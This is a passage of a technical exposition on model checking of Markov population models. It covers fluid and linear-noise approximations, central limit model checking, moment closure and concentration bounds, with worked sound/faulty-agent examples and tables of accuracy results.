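Bortolussi and Hillston's algorithm evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. It finds the times when each inner formula changes truth value in each state, then solves the Kolmogorov equations between these times. Every state has a second copy that collects the probability of having reached the goal there. At each switching time, the algorithm moves the probability in any state that has just become a goal to that state's copy, and discards the probability in any state that has just become unsafe. For an agent with n local states,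 applying this directly takes 4n² differential equations. Removing redundant variables reduces this to n² + n, or 20 for a client with four states.

The number of switching times could in principle be infinite, since even a smooth function can equal a threshold at infinitely many points of a finite interval. Bortolussi and Hillston exclude this by requiring the rates to be piecewise analytic, meaning that the time axis splits into finitely many intervals on which each rate is locally equal to a power series. Polynomials, exponentials and minimums of such functions are all piecewise analytic. In the models they studied, the probability crossed the threshold once or twice per state.

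For a finite population, a nested formula has two possible readings. The inner formula can refer to the agent's state and the clock alone, as above, or to the agent's state and the actual counts. The risk reaches 0.2 when about 2% of the agents are faulty, so in a population of 1,000 that starts with 10 faulty agents, φ becomes false under the second reading once about 20 are faulty. The time at which this happens varies between runs, so the probability for the outer formula rises gradually instead of jumping. An operator who can see the counts would want the second reading. Bortolussi and Hillston prove that the two readings agree for all sufficiently large N, as long as the formula is robust.

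### When the limit gives the right verdict

A model checker returns true or false, and its verdicts need not converge even when the probabilities do. In the limit, the probability that an agent sound at time 0 becomes faulty within 2 time units is exactly p* = 1 − 50/(e² + 49), or about 0.1133. In every finite population that starts with 1% of its agents faulty, the probability is slightly lower, because random fluctuations slow the spread on average. The formula "the probability is less than p*" is therefore true for every finite N but false in the limit.

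Bortolussi and Hillston prove that verdicts do converge for formulas that they call robust. A formula is robust if it meets three conditions:

- Small changes to the thresholds do not change its truth value at time 0.
- Wherever the probability for an inner formula meets its threshold, it crosses with a nonzero slope, and it does so only finitely many times.
- Inner formulas that an "and" or an "until" joins never switch truth value in the same state at the same moment.

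If the formula is robust and the rates are piecewise analytic, there is a size N0 such that, for every N ≥ N0, an agent in a population of size N satisfies the formula exactly when the limiting chain does. The theorem does not give N0, which depends on how far the limiting probability is from the threshold. In the example at t0 = 0, the limiting probability is 0.113 and the threshold is 0.2, so the verdict is right for any population whose true probability is within 0.087 of the limit.

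The slope condition prevents small errors from having large effects on an outer formula. At t0 = 0.69 the risk rises by about 0.15 per time unit, so an error of 0.01 in the probability moves the switching time by roughly 0.07. If the risk curve only touched the threshold at its peak, a tiny error could determine whether the inner formula switched at all.

Robustness also determines whether the algorithm finishes. A computer can calculate a probability to any required precision, but not always exactly. If the true value is 0.2003 and the threshold is 0.2, an error below 0.0003 is small enough to show which is larger. If the two are equal, no finite precision is enough to show it. Bortolussi and Hillston prove that their algorithm ends with the correct answer for every robust formula. For any formula, the thresholds that make it not robust form a set of measure zero, so a threshold drawn uniformly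 at random from 0 to 1 avoids them with probability 1. They therefore call the problem quasi-decidable. They conjecture that the full problem is undecidable, although the corresponding problem for chains with constant rates is decidable.

However, people do not choose thresholds at random, and zero is a natural choice in safety work. In the earlier example, each population starts with exactly one faulty agent. The probability that a sound agent becomes faulty within two time units is zero in the fluid limit but positive in every finite population, so the statement "the probability is at most 0" is true only in the limit. The convergence proof does not cover this case because it requires the limiting probability to differ from the threshold, and here both are zero. Fluid model checking can therefore support a claim that one agent's risk is below 1%, but not a claim that the agent will never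 become faulty.

### The client-server experiment

Bortolussi and Hillston tested the method on their client-server system. A client sends a request, waits, and then either receives a reply and thinks for a while or times out and recovers. There were twice as many clients as servers, and all agents started out ready. A server took 10 time units on average to process a request, and a waiting client timed out after 100 on average. The main comparison used 10 clients with 5 servers (N = 15) and 100 clients with 50 servers (N = 150).

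The fluid approximation was used to estimate the probability that a client times out within time T, and the probability that it does so before any server has replied to it. For the second property, the thinking state is unsafe because a client reaches it only after a reply. The fluid results agree closely with estimates from 10,000 simulated runs of the full system, even at N = 15. The agreement held when the starting time varied from 0 to 25, and for other mixtures from 10 clients with 2 servers up to 200 clients with 80.

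The journal paper shows this accuracy in plots and gives no numerical error values. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of a probability near 0.1 has a standard error of 0.003, so the comparison could not have revealed errors much smaller than that. The result also covers only one model. Latella and colleagues mention earlier work by Stefanek and colleagues in which fluid approximations were sometimes inaccurate because rates used a minimum, as the request and reply rates do here.

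The fluid calculation took about 200 milliseconds in every case. It was 100 times faster than simulation at N = 15 and 1,000 times faster at N = 150, which implies simulation times of roughly 20 and 200 seconds. An exact model checker can also handle the system easily at N = 15, where tracking one client and how many other agents are in each state gives at most about 49,000 states. At N = 150 this model has up to 16 billion states, while the limiting chain has four.

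In this system, a formula's truth value can also change with time. The formula "the probability of a timeout within 50 time units is below 0.167" changes truth value once in each of three client states, at about time 0.7 for a thinking client, 2.1 for one that is ready to send a request and 95.3 for one that is waiting.

### On-the-fly checking in discrete time

Latella and colleagues adapted the idea to synchronous agents. Their logic is a bounded form of PCTL, which resembles CSL but uses discrete time steps instead of continuous time. Their program, FlyFast, works on the fly, generating states only as it needs them.

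To find the probability of reaching a goal safely within m ticks, it applies a short recursive rule:

1. If the agent is in a goal state, return 1.
2. If it is in an unsafe state, or no ticks remain, return 0.
3. Otherwise, find every state that the agent could be in at the next tick, apply the rule to each with m − 1 ticks left, and return the average weighted by the transition probabilities.

The same procedure can run on the exact model or on its mean-field approximation. In the exact model, the procedure must consider every set of counts that could come next at each step. The approximation's difference equation gives a single next occupancy measure, so the procedure branches only on the agent's own moves. The program evaluates an inner formula at the tick where its value is needed, using the occupancy measure for that tick, so it needs no separate list of switching times.

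In the synchronous sound/faulty model from the previous section, again starting with 1% of the agents faulty, the rule gives a probability of 0.104 that a sound agent becomes faulty within 20 ticks, or two time units. The continuous model gives 0.113 because faults spread slightly faster in it.

The recursion can visit the same state at the same tick many times if agents move back and forth between states. Storing each result limits the work to one calculation per local state per tick. The number of calculations does not depend on N, with or without storage.

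### Properties that need a clock

Some properties concern the order and timing of events in a single run. Bortolussi and Lanciani give the example of an agent that, within time T, becomes infected again less than five time units after a recovery. A nested CSL formula could refer to the chance of reinfection at the moment of recovery, but it could not track whether the agent was then reinfected within that limit.

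Bortolussi and Lanciani use a timed automaton, a state machine with a clock, to track the agent's actions. When the agent recovers, the automaton resets the clock and waits for an infection. It accepts the run if the infection comes within five time units and returns to its starting state if it comes later. The method combines the agent's state, the automaton's state and whether the clock has passed five into a single state.

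The resulting process is no longer an ordinary Markov chain, because the clock runs out after exactly five time units rather than a random time. The rate at which clocks run out at time t depends on how many recoveries happened at time t − 5 and on how likely the agent was to avoid infection since then. The equations therefore refer to past values, making them delay differential equations, and the example needs nine of them. Bortolussi and Lanciani allow the automaton only one clock, because with several, resetting one would require recording the values of the others. They also report that numerical solutions were unstable for some models, and they left to a later paper the full proof that the equations compute the right probability.

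Their test model has the same form as the sound/faulty model, with a spread rate of 1.2 instead of 2 and 10% of agents infected at the start. They compared the results with 10,000 simulated runs for each population size:

| N | Mean relative error | Relative error at final time | Simulation time | Fluid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9.3% | 10.4% | 11.0 s | 0.47 s |
| 500 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 44.1 s | 0.40 s |
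| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 170.9 s | 0.40 s |

The final error of 0.03% at N = 1,000 is not reliable, since 10,000 runs cannot measure a relative difference that small unless the probability is extremely close to 1. At the start, when the true probability was close to zero, the relative error was above 600% for N = 250. This model needed a larger population for good accuracy than the client-server system did, probably because its spread rate of 1.2 is only slightly above its recovery rate of 1. The infected fraction settles near one sixth, about 42 agents out of 250, and a group that small fluctuates considerably.

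### Rewards

An operator may also want to know the total cost or hours of downtime that an agent accumulates. Such quantities are called rewards in model checking, even when they are costs. In the journal paper, Bortolussi and Hillston left rewards to future work, but expected the extension to be fairly straightforward for a finite time horizon. Bortolussi and Lanciani cite a separate 2015 paper by Bortolussi and Hillston on checking reward properties of individual agents.

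The expected time that an agent spends faulty shows how the calculation goes. This time the faulty state must not be absorbing, because the agent may recover and become faulty again. Solving the Kolmogorov equation with the original matrix Q(t) gives the probability that an agent which is sound at time 0 is faulty at time t:

$$f(t)=\frac{e^t-e^{-t}}{2\,(e^t+49)}.$$

Integrating f from 0 to 5 gives 0.68, so the agent is faulty for an average of 0.68 time units during the first five. If each faulty time unit costs 100 dollars, the expected cost is 68 dollars.

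The expected faulty time up to time 5 also converges as N grows. The real agent and its imaginary copy follow different paths up to time 5 with probability ε, which tends to zero. When they do, their faulty times differ by at most five units, so the expected values differ by at most 5ε. This bound requires the reward to be bounded. If a rare event could add a reward that grew with the population, a small probability of disagreement could still change the average substantially.

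## Checking the behaviour of the population as a whole

Suppose a population contains sound and faulty agents, and the sound ones can carry the workload only while at most 55% of the agents are faulty. The operator then needs the probability that the faulty fraction exceeds 55%. Fast simulation does not provide this probability because it covers only a fixed number of agents.

### What the fluid limit leaves out

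The fluid limit gives a single faulty fraction for each moment, so the probability that this fraction exceeds a threshold is either zero or one. Starting from 1%, the limiting fraction passes 45% at about time 6.1 and then approaches 50% from below. The probability of exceeding 45% is zero before then and one afterwards, while the probability of exceeding 55% is always zero. If the fraction equals the threshold exactly, the limit does not determine the probability. Bortolussi and Hillston (2015) write in *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* that treating the whole model in the fluid limit does not work for verifying stochastic systems because it removes all variability.

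A finite population fluctuates randomly. With 100 agents at the 50% equilibrium, about 50 recoveries and 50 new faults happen in each time unit, in random order. A surplus of six new faults is not unusual, and it is enough to raise the faulty share above 55%.

### The linear noise approximation

The proof of Kurtz's theorem showed that the random part of the faulty fraction has a variance of order 1/N, so its typical size is of order 1/√N. We can therefore write the fraction as

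$$X^N(t)=x(t)+\frac{Z(t)}{\sqrt N},$$

where Z(t) is a random quantity whose size hardly depends on N. Let C(t) be its variance. Two things change C during a short interval dt:

- The drift F acts on the gap between the population and the fluid limit. Near x, the drift differs from F(x) by about F′(x) times the gap, so the gap is multiplied by 1 + F′(x)dt. This multiplies the variance by about 1 + 2F′(x)dt.
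- Each event moves the fraction by 1/N and therefore moves Z by 1/√N, which adds 1/N to the variance. Events happen at total rate N·g(x), where g(x) = 2x(1 − x) + x, so together they add g(x)dt.

This gives a differential equation for the variance:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=2F'(x)\,C+g(x).$$

Because Z is the sum of many small random jumps, its distribution approaches a Gaussian (bell curve) as N grows. This Gaussian description of the fluctuations is called the linear noise approximation, or sometimes the central limit approximation. It is called linear because it replaces the drift near x(t) with a straight line.

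In the sound/faulty model F′(x) = 1 − 4x. At the equilibrium x = 1/2 the slope is −1 and g is 1, so dC/dt = 1 − 2C, and C settles at 1/2. The faulty fraction then has variance 1/(2N) and standard deviation 1/√(2N). A threshold of 55% is 0.05 above the mean. Dividing 0.05 by the standard deviation and looking up the Gaussian tail gives the probability of being above 55% at a given moment:

| N | Standard deviation | Gaussian probability | Exact probability |
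|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 24% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | about 8 × 10⁻¹³ | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

For the exact values we leave out the state with no faults, which a population at equilibrium almost never reaches. The long-run probability of having s sound agents is then proportional to

$$\frac{(N/2)^s}{s!\,(N-s)}.$$

The same variance equation applies before equilibrium. For a population that starts with exactly 1% of its agents faulty, C is about 3.8 at time 5, more than seven times its equilibrium value. The slope of the drift is positive while faults are rare, so early chance differences grow as faults spread. In a population of 1,000, the faulty fraction at time 5 has a mean of about 37.6% and a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. The probability that it exceeds 40% is about 35% for 1,000 agents, 11% for 10,000 and 0.004% for 100,000.

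With several local states, C becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=JC+CJ^{T}+G.$$

J contains the partial derivatives of the drift with respect to each fraction, and G sums the contributions of the jumps. The number of equations grows with the square of the number of local states and does not depend on N.

### Why the Gaussian tails are unreliable

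The convergence theorem concerns gaps of order 1/√N. A fixed gap of five percentage points is 0.7 standard deviations at N = 100 but 7 at N = 10,000, so it moves further into the tail as N grows, where the theorem provides less information. The Gaussian probability is nearly three times too high at N = 10,000 and about 7,500 times too high at N = 100,000.

The error can also go the other way. The Gaussian is symmetric and the true distribution is not, so the approximation underestimates the probability that the faulty fraction falls below 45%, by a factor of about 2.3 at N = 10,000 and about 3,000 at N = 100,000. If the dangerous event in a model were on the underestimated side, an operator would think the system much safer than it is.

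Convergence proofs do not guarantee a small relative error for events whose true probability goes to zero as the population grows. They show only that the absolute difference between the true and approximate probabilities goes to zero, so for such an event, an algorithm that always returned zero would satisfy the same theorem. An explicit bound for finite N would help, but Bortolussi, Cardelli and colleagues (2018) say in *Central Limit Model Checking* that they know of none for this approximation.

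A more basic problem is that such tiny probabilities assume the model is exactly right. Suppose the population also receives the software updates from the earlier example of common noise, one every ten time units on average. An update at equilibrium raises the faulty fraction from 50% to 60%, which then takes about 0.6 time units to fall back to 55%. A very large population therefore spends about 6% of its time above 55%, so leaving the updates out of the model would make the answer too small by a factor of nearly 10¹¹ at N = 10,000.

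### Counting the agents that have a property

In 2013, Bortolussi and Lanciani proposed using the linear noise approximation in model checking. Their method starts from a property of one agent and finds the probability that a given fraction of the agents has it. Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi (2017) extended it to more properties and models in *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations*.

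The input is a population model, a property of an individual agent's path, a time T and a range [a, b] for the fraction of agents that should have the property. A small automaton with a clock that never resets represents the property. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It combines the agent's local states with the automaton's states, so that each combined state records both what the agent is doing and how far it has progressed towards the property. A new variable counts the agents that have reached an accepting state.
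2. It solves the fluid equations and the variance equations for this larger model up to time T. If a time limit in the automaton passes, some transitions change, and the algorithm continues with the new equations from the current values.
3. It takes the mean and variance of the new count and integrates the Gaussian density from Na to Nb.

The output is an approximate probability, which the algorithm compares with the required bound.

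One example is the property "the agent has its first fault between time 0 and time 2", in a sound/faulty population of 1,000 that starts with 10 faulty agents. The combined model distinguishes agents that have never been faulty from those that have recovered. On average, 11.2% of the population has a first fault in this period. Solving the variance equations gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points, so the probability that more than 15% do so is about 22%.

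If the agents were independent, the standard deviation would be only 1.0 percentage point and the probability less than 0.01%. The independence that fast simulation shows for a few chosen agents therefore doesn't extend to the whole population. Each pair of agents is only slightly correlated, but 1,000 agents form about half a million pairs, and all of them are affected by the same chance events in the first ten faults.

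Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi tested the method on a worm epidemic with three local states (susceptible, infected and patched). They checked two properties:

- An infected node receives a patch before it infects another.
- A node catches the worm from another node in the network after a given time.

For each of five population sizes, they drew 20 random sets of parameters and compared the results with 5,000 simulated runs at 1,000 points in time. The table shows the absolute error in the probability, both averaged over everything and at the worst point for the worst set of parameters:

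| N | Patch property: average | Patch property: worst | Late-infection property: average | Late-infection property: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.022 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.12 |

The paper describes the approximation at N = 500 as practically indistinguishable from the simulated estimate. That fits the averages, but a worst-case error of 0.12 could easily change a verdict, and the operator of a particular system can't assume that its parameters are typical. The calculation took between 0.06 and 0.3 seconds at every population size, while 10,000 simulated runs took 22 to 43 seconds.

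Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi also ran a regression on their results to find what predicted the error. The two most useful predictors were the estimated probability and the error in the mean number of agents with the property.

### Exceeding a threshold at some moment

The probabilities so far each concern a single moment. An operator may also want to know whether the faulty fraction will exceed 55% at any time in the next five time units. This is harder to answer, because the fraction could be below 55% now and at the end of that period but above it in between.

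At N = 100, the linear noise approximation gives a 24% probability that the population is above the 55% threshold at a given moment. The probability that it is above the threshold at the start of the period, the end, or both is 42%. Including the midpoint raises this to 55%. Following the Gaussian process continuously gives a probability of roughly 95% that it crosses the threshold at some moment.

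Central limit model checking, developed by Bortolussi, Cardelli and colleagues, computes such probabilities. The input is a population model, a time window and a target region defined by linear inequalities on the counts, such as "more than 55 agents are faulty". Their examples are chemical reaction networks, with molecules as the agents.

Tracking every count as a Gaussian process would again require too many states. The method avoids this by tracking only the quantity in the inequality, which may be one count or a weighted sum of several. Any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, so its mean and variance are enough. The algorithm divides time into steps of length h and the range of the tracked quantity into cells, usually one agent wide. For each step it computes the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. At the sound/faulty equilibrium, if a fraction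 is y above 50%, then after time h its mean is ye^(−h) above 50% and its variance is (1 − e^(−2h))/(2N). The algorithm makes the target cells absorbing, as fluid model checking does with goal states, and outputs the probability in them at the end of the window. An until formula with two inequalities needs two tracked quantities.

This construction assumes that the tracked quantity's next value depends only on its current value. That is true of the sound/faulty model, where one fraction describes the whole population. In a model with more local states, the other counts may also help predict the next value, so the construction can introduce an additional error.

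The first test was a model of gene expression, in which a cell produces messenger RNA, which is then used to make a protein. The property was that the number of messenger RNA molecules reaches about 175. The mean never gets that high, so methods that use the time at which the fluid limit enters the region return a probability of zero. The relative difference between central limit model checking and estimates based on 30,000 simulated runs was 0.75% on average and at most 2.2%. With time steps of 5 seconds instead of 1.85, the largest error was 13%.

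The second test was a signalling network with seven kinds of molecule, where exact computation was not feasible:

| N | Time step | Average relative error | Largest relative error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 3.8% | 24% | 28 s |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 11% | 97 s |
| 800 | 0.5 | 2.9% | 14% | 39 s |
| 800 | 0.1 | 0.15% | 2.2% | 130 s |

Simulation took several hours per property. The improvement from N = 400 to N = 800 cannot be attributed to the larger N alone, because the threshold also changed, from 80 out of a possible 100 molecules to 180 out of 200. At N = 400, the error also tended to grow with the length of the time window, since each time step adds a small error.

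The accuracy for messenger RNA is encouraging because it concerns an event that the mean never reaches. However, Bortolussi, Cardelli and colleagues point out that such results depend much more on the quality of the Gaussian tail than results for regions that the mean enters do. They checked events likely enough to appear in 30,000 runs, which is little evidence of accuracy for events with a probability of one in a billion.

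### Moment closure

Moment closure works with the mean, the variance and higher averages of a finite population directly, without first taking a limit. The exact equation for the mean faulty fraction is

$$\frac{d}{dt}E[X]=E[X]-2E[X^2].$$

The mean therefore depends on the average of the square. The equation for the average of the square contains the average of the cube, and so on without end. A closure cuts off this sequence with an assumption about the higher averages. For example, assume that the distribution is symmetric around its mean m, so that its third central moment is zero. Two equations are then enough, where v is the variance:

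$$\frac{dm}{dt}=m-2m^2-2v,$$

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2(1-4m)v+\frac{3m-2m^2-2v}{N}.$$

For N = 100, the mean settles at 49.0% and the standard deviation at 7.1%. The mean is below the fluid value of 50% because fluctuations reduce the average drift, a correction discussed further in the next section.

Moments alone do not determine a probability, so we also have to choose a distribution that has them. Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi use the maximum entropy principle, which selects the distribution that adds the least information beyond the given moments. With only a mean and a variance, the result is a Gaussian.

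They also correct for the fact that counts are whole numbers. "More than 55 out of 100" means at least 56, and a Gaussian represents the outcome 56 by the interval from 55.5 to 56.5. The integration should therefore start at 55.5 instead of 55. These corrections account for nearly all of the error in the 55% calculation:

| Method, N = 100 | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
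| Fluid limit | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Linear noise | 50.0% | 7.1% | 24.0% |
| Linear noise, from 55.5 | 50.0% | 7.1% | 21.8% |
| Moment closure, from 55.5 | 49.0% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| Exact | 48.9% | 7.2% | 18.3% |

Moment closure takes the same input as the linear noise approximation, plus a choice of how many moments to keep, and produces a set of moments from which to reconstruct the probability. In the worm model with 20 nodes, Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi set all central moments from the fifth upwards to zero. For one set of parameters, this was slightly better than linear noise. For a second set, linear noise was not very accurate, and corrections from a related method, the system size expansion (which adds further terms in powers of 1/N), improved the estimate considerably. They reported no moment closure result for the second set because the maximum entropy calculation was numerically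 unstable.

They also used moment closure to correct the rates in the chain for a single agent. This reduced the average error from 0.0086 to 0.0039 at N = 20, but increased it from 0.0017 to 0.0028 at N = 100. The differences at N = 100 are too small for the 10,000 simulated runs to measure reliably, so the gain at N = 20 is more informative.

The amount of computation does not depend on N, but it grows roughly like n^k for n local states and corrections of order k. Unlike the linear noise approximation, a moment closure is not generally guaranteed to become exact as N grows. Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi describe the behaviour of many closures for large populations as unclear.

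### Logics for fractions of agents

CSL formulas for one agent have no direct way to say how many agents satisfy them. In 2013 Kolesnichenko, de Boer, Remke and Haverkort proposed a logic for this purpose in *A logic for model-checking mean-field models*. It places an ordinary CSL formula about one agent inside an outer formula about the expected fraction of agents that satisfy it. An example for the sound/faulty model is

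$$E_{\ge 0.9}\left(P_{\le 0.2}\left(\text{true}\;U^{[0,2]}\,\text{faulty}\right)\right).$$

This formula means that at least 90% of the agents are in a state from which the probability of a fault within 2 time units is at most 0.2. A checker first uses fluid model checking to find which local states satisfy the inner formula, then adds up the fluid fractions of those states. In a population that starts with 1% of its agents faulty, this total drops from 98% to zero at about time 0.69, when the sound state stops satisfying the inner formula. The whole formula then becomes false.

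The outer formula has a threshold for the fraction but none for the probability, because it concerns an expected value. At N = 100, the expected faulty fraction at equilibrium is at most 55%, even though the actual fraction exceeds 55% about 18% of the time.

The logic of Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi has both thresholds. One of their formulas for the worm model is

$$P_{\ge 0.8}\left(D\le \tfrac{N}{3}\right),$$

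where D is the number of nodes that catch the worm from other nodes twice within 4 time units, the first time between times 1 and 2. Read aloud, it is "with probability at least 0.8, no more than a third of the nodes are infected twice in this way". Checking it requires the distribution of D, and for this the algorithm uses the linear noise approximation or moment closure.

Whether a property with a probability threshold holds can depend on the population size. Suppose the property is that, with probability at least 0.95, at most 55% of the agents are faulty. In a population of sound and faulty agents at equilibrium, the probability that at most 55% are faulty is 82% for 100 agents and 99% for 1,000, so the property is false for the smaller population and true for the larger one.

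## How large the error is over a fixed time

The error of a mean-field approximation can mean three different things, and they differ enormously in size. Take the sound/faulty model with 10,000 agents at its 50% equilibrium:

- The error of one run is the gap between the faulty fraction in that run and the fluid limit. Its typical size shrinks like 1/√N. Here it is about 0.7 percentage points, the Gaussian spread of the previous section.
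- The error of the expected value is the gap between the average over all runs and the fluid limit. It shrinks like 1/N, and here it is about 0.01 percentage points.
- A proved bound is a level that the error exceeds with at most a stated probability. It can be far larger than the error itself.

An operator who pays for each hour that an agent is faulty mostly needs the expected value, while one who must never have more than 55% of agents faulty needs to know how individual runs behave. If other people have to rely on the answer, the operator needs a proved bound.

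### Putting numbers into the bound

The proof of Kurtz's theorem gave a failure probability of at most 4cTe^(2LT)/(Nε²). The 4 comes from the form of Doob's inequality that bounds the average of the largest squared noise. Another form works like Chebyshev's inequality, but for the whole path: it directly bounds the probability that the noise ever exceeds a given level, and it does not need the 4. The bound becomes

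$$P\left(\sup_{t\le T}|X^N(t)-x(t)|>\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{cT\,e^{2LT}}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the sound/faulty model c = 1.125 and L = 3. Suppose the operator wants the faulty fraction to stay within 0.05 of the fluid limit with 99% confidence. The right-hand side must then be at most 0.01, so

$$N\ge\frac{1.125\,T\,e^{6T}}{0.05^2\times 0.01}=45{,}000\,T\,e^{6T}.$$

For T = 1, e^6 is about 403 and the bound requires 1.8 × 10⁷ agents. For T = 10, e^60 is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the bound requires 5 × 10³¹ agents. If a fault lasts an hour on average, T = 10 is ten hours.

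The actual requirement is much smaller. Under the Gaussian approximation, a little over 3,000 agents should be enough for T = 10 if the population starts at equilibrium. If it starts with 1% of agents faulty, the operator would need roughly 15,000 to 20,000. With 10,000 agents, the typical gap in that case peaks at about 2.4 percentage points around time 4.

The approximation may still be accurate when the bound is this loose, but this proof cannot certify it. If the 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported followed this model, the formula would bound the failure probability by 6.05 at T = 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the operator would learn nothing from the bound. Bortolussi and Hillston likewise describe the bounds available for fluid model checking as "very loose".

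### Exponential bounds

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance of the noise. Darling and Norris also use the fact that each jump is small, which makes large deviations much rarer. For a model with d tracked fractions, their bound on the failure probability is

$$2d\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2AT}\right),\qquad \delta=\tfrac13\,\varepsilon e^{-LT}.$$

Here δ is the most noise the proof allows, and A is a bound on how fast the variance accumulates. When every jump has size at most J and events happen at total rate at most Q, an A slightly above QJ² is enough. In the sound/faulty model, J = 1/N and Q = 1.125N, so A is about 1.125/N, and the failure probability falls exponentially as N grows.

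The user therefore has to know the Lipschitz constant, the largest jump and the highest total event rate. The Chebyshev version requires only that the jumps have finite variance. A model in which a single event could occasionally affect a huge number of agents might satisfy only this weaker requirement.

The factor 1/3 in δ is the share of the tolerance allotted to noise. In the sound/faulty model, the initial state and the drift are exact, so the whole tolerance can be allotted to noise. The bound then requires 1.9 million agents at T = 1, about a ninth as many as before.

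The exponential bound's advantage over the Chebyshev bound grows quickly as the permitted failure probability falls. When that probability drops from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the Chebyshev requirement for T = 1 rises from 18 million agents to 180 trillion, while the exponential requirement rises only from 1.9 million to 7.8 million. Both requirements still contain the factor e^(2LT), so at T = 10 even the exponential bound requires 5 × 10³⁰ agents.

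Darling and Norris give the example of an epidemic in which infected individuals recover permanently. They plot a run with 1,000 individuals, 100 of them infected at the start, and an infection rate five times the recovery rate. With these rates, their formula guarantees a gap below 0.05 for one time unit only for populations of about 3 × 10¹⁴ or more.

They also show how to avoid a long time horizon when only the final size of the epidemic matters. The final size depends on the order of events, not their timing, so they rescale time so that recoveries happen at a constant rate. The epidemic then ends at a predictable time of at most 1, and the exponential bound applies to the fraction that was ever infected.

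They also show that the probability that any of k chosen individuals departs from its imaginary independent copy before time T is at most C′k√(log N/N), for large N and a constant C′ that depends on the infection rate and T. This gives a convergence rate for the fast simulation result. For 30,000 agents, √(log N/N) is about 0.019.

Similar bounds exist for discrete-time chains. In 2013 Luca Bortolussi and Richard Hayden published bounds on how far these chains deviate from their mean-field models. *A Quantitative Differential Equation Approximation for a Routing Model* (Luczak, 2012) proves concentration inequalities for discrete-time Markov chains and applies them to telephone calls that go through a third point when the direct line is busy. The proof uses a coupling, which runs two copies of the system on shared random numbers to track the difference between them.

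The synchronous sound/faulty model allows a simple bound of this type. Given the current faulty fraction, the agents move independently, so by Hoeffding's inequality the next fraction misses its expected value by more than η with probability at most 2e^(−2Nη²). The mean-field map is 1.1x − 0.2x², whose slope is between 0.7 and 1.1, so each tick multiplies an existing gap between the actual and mean-field fractions by at most 1.1. If no tick misses by more than η, the gap after ten ticks, or one time unit, is at most η(1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁹), which is about 15.9η. Setting this bound to 0.05 and adding the failure probabilities of the ten ticks requires about 390,000 agents. For 100 ticks, the requirement is about 4 × 10¹³.

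This bound depends only on the population size, the number of ticks and the largest slope. At T = 10 it is about seventeen orders of magnitude tighter than the continuous-time bound, and comparing the two shows why the continuous-time bound is so poor.

### Using the direction of the drift

The improvement comes from the sign of the slope, which the Lipschitz constant of 3 does not reflect. Darling and Norris call Grönwall's lemma "a blunt instrument" for this reason. They suggest studying how the differential equation carries a disturbance forward, since its effect sometimes shrinks with time, but they do not pursue this.

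For the sound/faulty model a better bound takes only a few lines. Let D be the gap between the faulty fraction X and the fluid limit x. The expected rate of change of D² is

$$2D\,\bigl(F(X)-F(x)\bigr)+\frac{g(X)}{N},$$

where F is the drift and g(X) is the event rate per agent, which is at most 1.125. The difference between the two drifts equals D(1 − 2X − 2x), so the first term is at most 2D². The squared gap therefore grows on average no faster than at rate 2, plus a small noise term. Doob's inequality then extends the result to the whole path:

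$$P\left(\sup_{t\le T}|D(t)|>\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{1.125\,(e^{2T}-1)}{2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound is tighter if the population starts at equilibrium. As long as the faulty fraction stays between 45% and 55%, the drift pushes it back towards 50%, so the first term in the rate of change of D² is never positive. The squared gap then grows on average by at most 1.125/N per time unit, and the failure probability is at most 1.125T/(Nε²), without the exponential factor.

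| Method | Agents needed, T = 1 | Agents needed, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, Chebyshev | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Lipschitz constant, exponential | 1.9 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Direction of the drift, any start | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Direction of the drift, start at equilibrium | 45,000 | 450,000 |

All four rows are rigorous and use the same model, tolerance (0.05) and confidence level (99%). For 30,000 agents, the third row's formula gives a failure probability of at most 4.8% at T = 1, which is at least usable. At equilibrium, the last formula gives at most 15% at T = 10.

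The Lipschitz bound needs only one constant, which a program can usually compute. The better bounds require a model-specific analysis of the drift. A similar analysis can be difficult for models with many local states, because a disturbance may shrink in one direction while it grows in another.

### Why expected values are more accurate

A single run is above the fluid limit about as often as below it, so most of the error cancels in the average. Gast (2017), in *Expected Values Estimated via Mean-Field Approximation are 1/N-Accurate*, gave the general result that the expected value of a performance measure differs from the mean-field prediction by an amount of order 1/N, not 1/√N.

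The proofs compare two ways of moving through time. Allmeier and Gast (2021), in *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems*, use the following argument:

1. Run the random population up to some time s, then switch off the randomness and follow the differential equation to the final time t. The result is a prediction that depends on s.
2. At s = 0 the prediction is the fluid limit, and at s = t it is the actual state of the population. The total error is therefore the accumulated change in the average prediction as s moves from 0 to t.
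3. Between s and s + ds, events may move the population by jumps of size 1/N. The part of their effect that is proportional to the jump size cancels exactly, because the drift is by definition the average effect of the jumps.
4. What remains is proportional to the square of the jump size, 1/N². Events happen at a rate of order N, so the total is of order 1/N.

This argument requires the prediction to depend smoothly on the starting point. A rate with a corner, such as the minimum in the client-server model, fails this condition at the corner, but Kurtz's theorem still applies.

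### The refined mean-field approximation

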